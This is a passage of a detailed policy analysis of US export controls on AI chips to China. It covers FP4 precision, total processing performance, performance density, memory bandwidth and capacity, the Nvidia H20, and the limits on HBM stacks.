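The difficulty with FP4 is rounding, because small errors can add up over a long training run. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version of the format, a number can have only eight absolute values before scaling (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6). Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks these values to fit.

At the end of 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. Most models that year still used 16-bit formats, though FP8 was spreading. OpenAI had used FP4 for part of the arithmetic in its open model GPT-OSS, but some of the numbers had more than 4 bits, so the calculations had to run on the chip's 8-bit units and gained nothing from the faster FP4 hardware. Google and Anthropic relied on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which didn't support 4-bit training.

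Research results were more encouraging. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens stayed close to an FP8 version, with a small gap opening late in the run. But part of the model still seems to need higher precision in long runs. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues trained models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. They kept the last 15 percent of the layers in a 16-bit format, and the models' final training errors were less than 1.2 percent and 0.81 percent higher, respectively, than those of 16-bit versions. When they put every layer of the smaller model in FP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

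They also found that the ranking of different FP4 methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens and that weaker methods often looked better at first, which is a reason for caution about short benchmarks. According to Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, 512 Blackwell Ultra chips, the type that includes the B300, finished a standard pre-training test in 64.6 minutes using FP4, 1.9 times as fast as the same number of ordinary Blackwell chips in an earlier FP8 run. A test of about an hour can measure FP4's speed but not whether a run of several months would stay accurate.

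Developers who use FP4 for large models have so far gained much less speed than its peak figures suggest. In November 2026, the US company Thinking Machines Lab described in *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* how it trained a model called Inkling 2 Small on GB300 systems. It used FP4 in the expert layers for the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and kept the backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the weights, in FP8. Random rounding errors in the backward pass tend to average out, but a consistent bias can compound from step to step. The method made pre-training 8 percent faster and reinforcement learning 20 percent faster than using FP8 throughout.

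The forward pass accounts for only about a third of the operations in training, which explains much of the difference between 8 percent and a threefold peak. Even if all of it ran three times as fast, the whole run would be only about 29 percent faster, and Thinking Machines Lab used FP4 for just part of the forward pass. The company also found that communication between GPUs became a bottleneck once the calculations sped up. TPP rates the GB300 50 percent higher because of its FP4 units, so it considerably overstates the chip's performance in this kind of pre-training.

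Nvidia's own recipes don't use FP4 for everything either. Its recipe for MaxText, a library for training language models, uses FP4 only in the feed-forward layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and keeps attention in higher precision. A test on B200s supports weighting by bit length. The chip's peak speed is four times as high in FP4 as in 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that low-precision formats raised training speed by at most about 1.6 times. Operations per second would have greatly overstated that gain, whereas the B200's TPP is the same in FP4 as in 16-bit arithmetic.

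FP4 is more common in inference, but decode benefits mainly because smaller weights take less time to read from memory. Older Hopper chips get that benefit too, because they can store weights in 4 bits and convert them to a longer format for the multiplication. Nvidia released a version of its 550-billion-parameter model Nemotron 3 Ultra, compressed from 1,121 GB to 352 GB, that works on both Hopper and Blackwell. Blackwell runs the 4-bit parts on FP4 units, while Hopper multiplies the 4-bit weights by 16-bit inputs. IFP expects the faster FP4 units to help more in prefill, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, but only for models with enough of their weights in pure FP4.

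Choosing which speed to use is even harder for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia quotes FP4 speeds of 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference, which give TPPs of 140,000 and 200,000. Under the instruction to use the highest claimed speed, Rubin's TPP would be 200,000, provided that the inference figure doesn't depend on sparsity.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

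TPP does not account for utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on a real task. CSET points out that the peak figure assumes that cooling is adequate, all the data is already in the chip's registers, memory bandwidth is not a bottleneck and no calculation has to wait for another. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that Nvidia calculates its chips' peak speeds at the boost clock, a rate a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats and slows down.

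These assumptions are roughly right for training. *How To Scale Your Model* puts an H100's usual speed at 80 to 85 percent of its peak. The assumptions are badly wrong for decode. By the earlier estimate for Llama 3 8B, an H100 uses about 8 percent of its FP16 peak when serving 119 users at once, and about 0.3 percent with a single user.

A TPP threshold can rank chips in the wrong order because low utilisation doesn't affect them all equally. A chip with less arithmetic speed and the same memory leaves less of its arithmetic capacity unused. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 (4,000 GB per second against 3,350). Serving the same 119 users, it would need 20 milliseconds to read the 80 GB of weights and cache for each step, and about 13 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Memory is still the limit, so the H20 could produce up to about 6,000 tokens per second, a fifth more than the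 H100, with less than a sixth of its TPP. These are upper limits from the roofline model, and benchmarks better show how the chips compare in practice.

TPP also doesn't measure memory. The H100 and H200 differ only in memory, so they have the same TPP, but IFP cites Nvidia's claim that the H200 can be up to twice as fast in language model inference. One reason is that a large model leaves little room for the KV cache in the H100's memory, so the chip can serve fewer users at once.

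### CPUs that cross the line

BIS probably didn't mean to restrict central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. It left them off the list of example chips in 3A090, although it named them in a separate entry that it updated at the same time. But the limit applies to any chip with enough TPP. CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to need an expedited licence for China. Three Prodigy CPUs from the chip company Tachyum, and Tesla's D1 chip, might need a full licence.

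CPUs reach the limit because designers have added units that multiply matrices. With these units, a server can run AI models without the delay and more complicated software involved in sending data to a separate accelerator. Alibaba's cloud business has advertised Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models. CSET knew of few cases where anyone trained new models on CPUs, so the limit applies here to chips useful mainly for inference, the task for which TPP is the worst measure.

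TPP is also harder to calculate for a CPU. CPU documentation rarely gives speed in TOPS, so CSET usually had to multiply the operations each core can do per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The result depends on which clock speed the exporter chooses. An imaginary CPU with 60 cores that each do 2,048 FP8 operations per cycle would have a TPP of about 2,950 at a boost speed of 3 billion cycles per second, and about 1,970 at a base speed of 2 billion. One of the limits in 3A090 starts at 2,400, so the choice of clock speed could decide whether the exporter needs a licence. CSET used the boost speed where the maker published one, and recommended that BIS set a standard.

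Other equipment falls outside the limit because of its type, regardless of its TPP. BIS told commenters that 4A090 covers general-purpose computers and that it wouldn't classify a router, a network security appliance or a DNA sequencer as one. It could exempt CPUs in a similar way. CSET warns that this would give China more chips for inference and could free up its AI chips for developing new models. However, keeping the limit on CPUs may push Chinese buyers towards domestic ones, and China provided 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023. CSET expects that Intel and AMD could easily make versions for China by disabling the matrix units. In 2021 Intel similarly disabled one set of instructions in its Alder Lake CPUs through low-level software, and it later disabled them permanently in the hardware.

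## Performance density

BIS added performance density in 2023 to stop buyers from making up for weaker data-centre chips by ordering more of them. The measure divides a chip's TPP by its area, so two chips with the same TPP can fall under different rules if one is larger.

### What counts as area

The formula is

performance density = TPP / applicable die area

with the area in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the applicable die area as the area of all logic dies, the ones that calculate rather than store data, if their manufacturing process uses non-planar transistors. These rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. According to CSET, factories typically use them in processes of 16 nanometres (nm) and below, where a smaller number means more tightly packed transistors.

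A Commerce Department official clarified in November 2023 that exporters should count a logic die's caches, the small, fast memories built into it, but not separate memory stacks such as HBM. Flat transistors don't count, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by attaching a large, cheap die from an old factory.

Published die areas for the same chip vary slightly, which matters when its performance density is near a limit. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), a Rhodium Group note, gives the Nvidia A100's area as 826 square millimetres and its density as 6.04. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists the area as 840 square millimetres, which would make the density 5.94. Both densities are slightly above the strictest limit of 5.92.

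### The workaround with many small chips

Buyers could easily have got around a limit on TPP alone by using small chips. Goujon and Kleinhans give the H100's performance density as 19.45, so a die of about 247 square millimetres with the same density would have a TPP of 4,800. A designer could have sold dies just below that size, and a little over three of them would have matched the H100's TPP with the same total amount of silicon.

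Small dies are also cheaper to make, because each defect ruins less silicon. Goujon and Kleinhans illustrate this with a wafer that has 20 random defects. If the wafer holds 600 phone processors of about 98 square millimetres each, 580 work, but if it holds 66 A100s, only 46 work.

Under the density limits, a data-centre chip as dense as the H100 stays outside the controls only if its TPP is under 1,600, which limits its area to about 82 square millimetres. A buyer would need ten of these chips to match an H100, and would have to connect them all and give each one its own memory. The workaround is therefore less practical but still legal.

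### The grid

The entry has two categories for processors. A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The weaker chips in 3A090.b have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. For data-centre chips, this gives the following grid:

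| TPP | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Neither | Neither | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Neither | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

Under the 2023 rule, BIS reviewed licence applications for data-centre chips in 3A090.a bound for China with a presumption of denial. Those in 3A090.b could be exported under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which also covered the RTX 4090. The exporter notified BIS under a 25-day process and could ship the chips if BIS didn't object. BIS created 3A090.b for chips that a developer with enough money could still use to train large models. Goujon and Kleinhans call it a grey zone, because a company designing a chip for it had to consider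 that BIS might tighten the limits later.

They also note that BIS set the 5.92 limit just below the A100's density. The table below places the A100 and other data-centre chips on the grid. The L4, H20, L20 and L2 figures come from Tom's Hardware and the rest from Goujon and Kleinhans.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI250 | 5,792 | 3.76 | 3A090.a |
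| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | 3A090.b |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Neither |
| Google TPU v3 | 1,968 | 3.04 | Neither |
| Nvidia L4 | 1,936 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Neither |
| Nvidia L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Neither |

The TPU v4's TPP is under 4,800, so it falls under 3A090.a only because of its performance density. The V100 and TPU v3 are older chips of the kind that BIS did not want to restrict.

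To fall outside both categories, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs more than 500 square millimetres of silicon, one with 2,400 needs more than 1,500, and one just under 4,800 needs almost 3,000. *Defying Moore* puts the largest die a factory can print at about 830 square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a single die must therefore have a TPP below 2,400 to avoid the controls.

### How the H20 fits

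The H20 performs 296 trillion FP8 operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. It shares the H100's die design, and dividing the H100's TPP by its density gives an area of about 814 square millimetres. The H20's density is therefore 2,368 divided by 814, or about 2.9.

The H20 falls just outside 3A090.b. Its TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400, the level at which a density of 1.6 would be enough for it to be controlled. Its density is also below 3.2, the limit for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. Nvidia kept the H20 within the range that BIS had left uncontrolled for chips like the V100, but gave it modern HBM.

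The other two chips in Nvidia's 2023 range for China are just as close to a limit. The L20's density is about 2 percent under 3.2, and the L2's TPP is 3.5 percent under 1,600. The L2 uses the same die design as the L4, so Nvidia had to cut the L4's arithmetic speed by only a fifth to move from the strictest category to no control.

### The data-centre test

Gaming cards often use the same die designs as data-centre cards, so density can't separate them. Tom's Hardware lists the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, with the same TPP as the L4. Sending an L4 to China requires a licence, but sending the gaming card doesn't, because a note in the entry exempts chips with a TPP under 4,800 if the maker has neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. BIS added the note so that the new limits wouldn't cover more and more consumer chips as gaming cards became denser.

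The maker can't pass the test just by changing its advertising. Thea Kendler, then the assistant commerce secretary for export administration, said that a chip's technical characteristics could show that it was designed for data centres even if nobody marketed it that way. Tom's Hardware expected BIS to treat an RTX 4070 Ti as a data-centre product if a maker fitted it with a cooler suited to server racks, so whether a chip needs a licence could depend on its cooler.

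Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more need only a notification, so the 2023 rule treated the RTX 4090 like the L40, a data-centre card with the same die design and little more than half the TPP. This is reasonable if gaming cards are hard to use in large clusters, which is CSET's explanation for the exemption. But the exemption depends on the use the maker intended, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server. In 2023 BIS asked for public comments on how to define the exempt chips more precisely, and its February 2025 text kept the same wording.

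### What density stands for

CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Better designs and manufacturing processes fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre, which usually saves energy and makes training cheaper. If the proxy works, density should track the manufacturing process and the cost and energy use of each operation.

Performance density is a poor indicator of the manufacturing process, because a designer can lower a chip's density without changing how the factory makes it. The H100 and H20 are made with the same process, yet the H100's density is 6.7 times the H20's. The H20's density is closer to that of the V100, a chip from 2017.

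Density is a better guide to cost, though it exaggerates the differences. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 provides 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. The H200 has the same processor die as the H100, so its density is also 6.7 times the H20's, but it provides only about twice as much TPP per dollar. These figures use selling prices, which depend on what Nvidia thinks buyers will pay as well as on its costs.

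Manufacturing costs follow a similar pattern. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a circuit from a 12 nm process to a 5 nm one shrinks its area by 78 percent and cuts its power use by 57 percent. The cost per transistor falls by only 48 percent, because the newer wafers are more expensive. At 3 nm the area shrinks by another third or so, but transistors cost almost the same as at 5 nm.

Disabling arithmetic units raises a chip's energy use per computation, at least judging by rated power. The H20 is rated at 400 watts and provides about 6 TPP per watt, while a 350-watt version of the H100 provides about 35. Disabling units saves little power in the rest of the chip, such as the memory and its connections. The density limits therefore made training on compliant chips more expensive, even though Nvidia could keep using an advanced process.

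Makers can also lower performance density by enlarging the die, for example by adding caches, which count towards its area. They could make part of the chip from cheaper silicon, because a square millimetre of logic die counts the same whether it comes from a 12 nm or a 5 nm factory. On paper, 123 square millimetres of silicon with the H100's performance density would provide almost 2,400 TPP, and another 630 square millimetres of 12 nm caches and connections would bring the density under 3.2. According to *Defying Moore*, a 12 nm wafer costs less than half as much as a 5 nm one. The TPP limits still cap the chip's speed, so this would make compliant chips cheaper but no faster.

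### Specialised chips on older processes

*Defying Moore* also estimates the gain from moving an AI chip from 12 nm to 3 nm while keeping the die at about 800 square millimetres. Peak arithmetic speed would increase 14.5-fold, because the chip would have 6.7 times as many arithmetic units running about 2.2 times as fast. Memory bandwidth would stay the same, since a 12 nm chip can also use HBM. For language models, the study assumes that arithmetic limits 64 percent of the running time, memory bandwidth limits 26 percent, and delays limit the rest. The whole task would run at most 2.9 times as fast, because the newer process mainly speeds up the arithmetic.

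The study checked this method on two real chips of nearly equal size, the V100 and the A100. The A100's density is about 2.5 times the V100's. In six standard AI training tasks, the A100 was between 1.2 and 2.2 times as fast as the V100. These results were close to the predicted speed in most cases but well below it for a recommendation model.

The study then simulated specialised 12 nm chips that leave out hardware GPUs need for other work and move data more efficiently. The first, G7, has about the same peak speed as the 7 nm A100, but in the simulation it was on average 2.5 times as fast in inference and 2.2 times as fast in training. A larger design, G5, was 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 in inference and 1.1 times as fast in training, despite a lower peak speed.

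Under the rule's formula, G7 would have a density of about 10.4, well above the A100's, because it needs only 498 square millimetres to reach the same TPP. A high density therefore doesn't prove that a chip was made in an advanced factory. If G7 were a real product, an American exporter would need a licence to send it to China, but the rule could not stop a Chinese company from making a similar chip in a domestic 12 nm factory.

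These results are weak evidence about today's AI models. Nobody had built the chips, and the tests covered image recognition, speech, recommendations and BERT, which doesn't generate text token by token. G5 was slower than the H100 at training BERT. G7 has only 16 GB of memory, which the FP16 weights of Llama 3 8B alone would fill. The study names software as a major obstacle, since a new type of chip can't simply run programs written for Nvidia's GPUs.

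### Density and inference

Density can indicate how cheaply a chip handles prefill, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. It is nearly useless for judging decode, because density doesn't depend on memory bandwidth or capacity. The L4 and L2 both have 300 GB per second of memory bandwidth, so the roofline model gives them the same maximum decode speed when memory is the limit. Yet the L4 falls in the strictest category and the L2 in none.

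The limits may even encourage chips that are good at decode. A maker that has to cut arithmetic speed can keep or improve the memory, as Nvidia did with the H20. In FP16, the H20 can perform 37 operations for each byte it reads from memory (148 trillion operations per second divided by 4 trillion bytes per second), compared with about 295 for the H100. It therefore needs a much smaller batch to keep its arithmetic units busy, and its theoretical decode speed is higher than the H100's.

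The ceilings for lenient review in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) don't include density, so the H200 can qualify with a density more than three times the 5.92 limit. But density still determines whether many weaker chips need a licence at all. It also affects the November 2026 rule on remote access, which applies to chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

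## Memory bandwidth and memory capacity

Neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory. During decode, memory bandwidth sets how fast the chip generates each token, and memory capacity sets how large a model it can hold and how many users it can serve at once.

### One model on two chips

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 70 GB, which fits on a single H100 (80 GB) or H20 (96 GB). With one user, the chip reads all 70 GB for each token. The H20 reads 4,000 GB per second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens per second. The H100 reads 3,350 GB per second and can produce at most about 48. For a single user, the H20, which Nvidia built to stay under the US limits, therefore has a maximum speed about 19 percent higher than the H100, which those limits cover.

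The H100's faster arithmetic helps only when many users share each read of the weights. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per weight. With 37 users, the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and the same time to do the arithmetic. Under the roofline model, arithmetic limits its speed beyond that point. The H100 reaches the same point at about 295 users.

Above 37 users, the H20's total output stays at about 2,100 tokens per second. The H100 matches that output at about 44 users, and its output keeps rising with more users until it reaches a maximum of about 14,100 tokens per second. That is 6.7 times the H20's maximum, the same as the ratio between the two chips' arithmetic speeds.

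### How the KV cache caps the batch

These figures leave out the KV cache. Its size for one user is

2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for keys and values, and the KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values that each layer keeps. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 8 KV heads of 128 numbers each. If the cache is also stored in 8 bits per number, each token of text adds about 164 kilobytes. A text of 4,096 tokens needs 0.67 GB, and one of 32,000 tokens needs 5.2 GB.

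After loading the weights, a single H100 has 10 GB left, enough for 14 users with texts of 4,096 tokens and far short of the 295 users it would need to keep its arithmetic units busy. The H20 has 26 GB left, enough for 38 users. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their full memory, so each user gets about 42 tokens per second on either one, but the H20 serves 2.7 times as many users.

Operators can change this by linking chips. Eight linked chips need only one copy of the weights between them, which leaves most of their memory for the cache. The table gives upper limits from the roofline model for this 70-billion-parameter model, assuming that the operator fills all the memory and that the links between chips add no delay.

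| Chips | Length of each text | Users on H100s | Total tokens per second, H100s | Users on H20s | Total tokens per second, H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 tokens | 14 | about 590 | 38 | about 1,600 |
| 1 | 32,000 tokens | 1 | about 45 | 4 | about 175 |
| 8 | 4,096 tokens | 849 | about 35,600 | 1,040 | about 16,800 |
| 8 | 32,000 tokens | 108 | about 4,500 | 133 | about 5,500 |

The H100s outperform the H20s only in the third row, where arithmetic speed limits the H20s. Even there, the H100s are about 2.1 times as fast, although their arithmetic speed is 6.7 times as high. Each extra user adds a cache that the chips must read, so the H100s still spend about two thirds of the time waiting for memory. With eight chips of each kind, the H20s overtake the H100s once texts are longer than roughly 9,000 tokens.

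Advocates of tighter controls often say that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The claim goes back to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published before the H20 went into mass production. They put the gain for language models at over 20 percent, which is close to the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth. The figure fits cases where memory is the limit, such as serving a single user or processing long texts, but not a large group of chips serving many short requests.

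### The H100 against the H200

The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, so comparing the two is the clearest test of how much memory matters. Nvidia claims that the H200 has up to twice the H100's throughput on Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model with the same number of parameters as the example above. The H200 has only 1.43 times the H100's bandwidth, which cannot explain a doubling by itself, so the rest must come from its 76 percent larger capacity.

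With 8-bit weights and texts of 4,096 tokens, one H200 has enough memory for 105 users at once, compared with 14 for an H100. Under the roofline model, the H200's maximum decode output is then about six times the H100's. Nvidia's figure is much lower, which is plausible because real requests also include prefill, where the two chips are about equally fast, and operators don't fill all of the memory with cache.

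The advantage shrinks when operators link chips. By the same calculation, eight H200s can produce about 1.5 times as many tokens as eight H100s, only slightly more than the ratio of their bandwidths. Extra capacity matters most when a model almost fills the chip's memory. Its value depends on which models people run, so capacity is awkward to use as a fixed limit.

### The 2026 argument for more capacity and less arithmetic

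Some designers conclude that decode needs a different kind of chip. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that GPUs have far too much arithmetic speed for decode and far too little memory. A buyer who needs enough memory to hold the whole model must also buy arithmetic speed that decode doesn't need. An H100 has about 12.4 trillion FP16 operations per second for each gigabyte of memory, and an H200 has 7.0 trillion.

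Mixture-of-experts models make the mismatch worse. In DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with as many parameters and experts as DeepSeek-V3, each expert processes on average only one token in 32. Yuan and Long calculate that, with 4-bit weights, an H100 would need about 4,700 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy. But a server with eight H100s has enough memory for the caches of only about 2,200 users with 32,000-token texts. On such a server, DeepSeek-R1 has produced about 620 tokens per second, or 0.6 percent of what the chips' arithmetic speed would allow.

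Large operators can get around this problem. DeepSeek spreads the experts across 144 H800s and serves enough users to keep them all busy, which raises the share to between 20 and 25 percent. In Yuan and Long's cost model, a million tokens cost about $21 on an eight-H100 server that gives 16 users a comfortable speed, and about $0.26 on a cluster of 96 GPUs.

The paper proposes a chip for everyone who can't fill such a cluster. Its example is Skymizer's HTX-301, which uses an old 28 nm process and the ordinary DDR5 memory found in personal computers. A card with eight of these chips costs about $19,000 and has 512 GB of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-R1 at 4-bit precision, but its bandwidth is only 819 GB per second. A $28,000 server with four smaller cards serves two users at about 20 tokens per second each, for about $12 per million tokens. The paper promotes a single commercial product,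 and its own numbers limit the argument, because $12 is about 46 times the large cluster's own cost per million tokens.

The HTX-301 is still a useful test for export rules. The large card's TPP is about 470, far below the lowest limit in 3A090, and its bandwidth is below any limit US officials are known to have used. Neither kind of limit would cover the machine, though it can run a frontier-sized model slowly and for few people. A limit on memory capacity would cover it, but would also cover many harmless computers, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory, more than an H100 has. No US rule so far limits a chip's memory capacity.

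### The limit on HBM stacks

US rules first restricted memory in December 2024, with a limit on separate HBM stacks. According to The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, a stack exported to China must have a bandwidth below 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre. BIS created a licence exception for certain less advanced stacks, according to the exporter notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024).

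The limit of 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre is strict. The H20's six stacks together deliver 4,000 GB per second, or about 670 each. To stay within the limit, a stack that fast would need an area of more than 200 square millimetres, about twice the size of a real one. Relating bandwidth to area makes sense because only so many stacks fit along the edge of a processor, so a chip maker can't easily replace a few fast stacks with many slow ones.

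The purpose of the limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was to slow China's production of its own AI chips. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists the limit first among eight measures, and BIS restricted more of the equipment for making HBM at the same time. The limit worked less well than its strictness suggests. Grunewald and Akula (2026) report in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an AI Frontiers article, that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks from Samsung before the limit took effect, 7 million of them in the final month. That is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

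Buyers also exploited the exemption for HBM already attached to a processor. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors, so that someone in China could remove them. SemiAnalysis judged from those companies' falling revenue that this trade had stopped. But the exemption also covers processors meant to be used as sold, so a Chinese company that could not buy a single stack of HBM3 could still buy an H20 containing six.

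### The April 2025 licence letter

The government restricted exports of the H20 in an April 2025 letter that set its criteria by memory and interconnect bandwidth. According to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025), the government cited the risk that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China.

This reason and the criteria for choosing chips don't quite match. US rules already restricted chips bound for Chinese supercomputers, which they define by combined arithmetic speed. Shortly before Nvidia disclosed the letter, IFP had argued that an order of about 1.3 million H20s was bound to break these rules, because complying would have meant spreading the chips over roughly 500 data centres with fewer than about 2,700 each. That argument rests on total arithmetic speed and would apply to any AI chip. The letter's criteria, however, were based on bandwidth, the H20's main strength. Tom's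 Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) notes that the H20 is barely suitable for traditional scientific supercomputing, which needs 64-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia's filing contains no numbers. The figures that became public came from Intel, which told its Chinese clients when its own chips would need a licence. The Financial Times reported on Intel's notice, and investingLive and TrendForce (2025) passed on Reuters' summary. A chip needs a licence if it reaches any of these three limits:

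| Specification | Reported limit | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total DRAM bandwidth | 1,400 GB per second | 4,000 |
| Input-output bandwidth | 1,100 GB per second | 900, counting NVLink only |
| Sum of the two | 1,700 GB per second | 4,900 |

DRAM includes HBM, GDDR and DDR. The H20 fell under the letter because of its memory bandwidth, which is almost three times the limit. Its NVLink connection alone would have stayed under the second limit. The reported limits are much lower than the H20's specifications, although Nvidia described the letter as covering chips that match the H20. Either the government used different wording for each company or Nvidia summarised its letter loosely.

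Because the limits were in private letters, outsiders had to guess at them. The investment bank Jefferies estimated a cap on memory bandwidth of 1,700 to 1,800 GB per second, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to launch cheaper AI chip for China* (2025). That conflicts with Intel's figure of 1,400 GB per second. The most likely explanation is that Jefferies mistook the limit on combined memory and I/O bandwidth for a limit on memory bandwidth alone.

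According to the same Reuters report, Nvidia planned to respond with a new chip based on a server graphics card, with GDDR7 memory in place of HBM and a price of $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20. The Chinese brokerage GF Securities expected the chip to have a bandwidth of about 1,700 GB per second. A buyer would then need about 2.4 of the new chips to match one H20's bandwidth, at a cost of about $15,000 to $19,000. Under the earlier limits, Nvidia had cut the H20's arithmetic speed but given it better memory than the H100's. A bandwidth limit ruled that out, and the new chip would have been worse than the H20 at decode.

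Nobody learned how well the limits would have held over time. According to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration signalled in late July that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China.

### The case for limiting memory bandwidth

No rule limited memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 six HBM stacks, one more than the H100. In August 2025, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, argued on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that the H20 had become more valuable since its launch, because reasoning models generate far more tokens and developers also train on generated text. He accepted that the H20 was a poor chip for training.

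Heim's second point is that a maker can easily raise bandwidth. Rumours at the time described a version of the H20 called the H20E, with a newer type of HBM that could have reached 5,000 GB per second or more. The processor would have been unchanged, so TPP and performance density would have stayed the same. Without a limit on memory, a designer can repeat this with each generation of HBM.

The argument also depends on what China can make for itself. Heim compared the H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second with 3,200 for the Ascend 910C, which uses HBM that Huawei could no longer legally import. According to Grunewald and Akula, two South Korean companies and one US company make 97 percent of the world's HBM. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's leading DRAM maker, was producing a generation of memory comparable to what South Korean firms first made in 2016. Importing accelerators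 therefore gives China the component it finds hardest to produce. IAPS, a US think tank, reaches a similar result for the H200 in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. Exporting the maximum allowed 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026, and its computing power for inference by even more.

Grunewald and Akula want BIS to base its limits on the best chips China can mass-produce rather than on the American frontier. Most of their recommendations concern HBM stacks and the machines for making them, but the principle would also suit a bandwidth limit on whole chips. By that standard, the ceiling of 6,500 GB per second that BIS adopted in January 2026 is generous, since it is twice the Ascend 910C's bandwidth.

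In 2025, IFP suggested two ways to write such a limit. BIS could control any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that it already controls as a separate stack, or add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and performance density. The first is simpler because the definitions already exist, but it covers only HBM, so a chip that reached high bandwidth with GDDR7 would escape it. The second covers both types of memory and lets BIS adjust the threshold.

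A bandwidth limit mostly spares harmless chips, because consumer devices rarely use HBM and so usually have less memory bandwidth than data-centre chips. Yuan and Long list Apple's Mac Studio, a powerful desktop computer, at 819 GB per second. Their figures for the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card, imply about 1,800 GB per second, which is above the 2025 letter's reported limit. But those figures also imply a TPP of about 6,700, so the existing TPP limit already covers the card.

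The strongest objection to limiting memory bandwidth is that buyers can combine the bandwidth of several chips, just as they can combine TPP. Three chips that each hold a third of a model can read their parts at the same time, which gives three times the bandwidth of one chip. A bandwidth limit therefore makes each token more expensive but doesn't cap the speed buyers can reach. Heim regarded the number of chips as the more important issue, and said that if he could ask for only one change, it would be a smaller quantity. US officials put Huawei's 2025 output at about 200,000 AI chips, while forecasts had Nvidia selling China a million H20s.

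### What counts as total DRAM bandwidth

The January 2026 rule, which uses a memory limit alongside a TPP limit, is the first published US rule to set a number for a whole chip's memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "total DRAM bandwidth" as the combined bandwidth, in GB per second, between a chip and its DRAM, including both DRAM in the same package, such as HBM, and DRAM outside it, such as GDDR.

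In the notes to the definition, BIS requires that all bandwidth to DRAM count as either interconnect bandwidth or DRAM bandwidth, wherever the memory is. Otherwise, a maker could move some DRAM to the far end of a fast link to another device and leave it out of the total. The rule caps DRAM bandwidth but not interconnect bandwidth or the capacity of the packaged DRAM. The exporter must still report those two figures, and a laboratory must confirm them.

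The definition suits GPUs because they keep a model's weights in DRAM, but it omits the other type of memory a chip can run a model from.

### Chips that run models from SRAM

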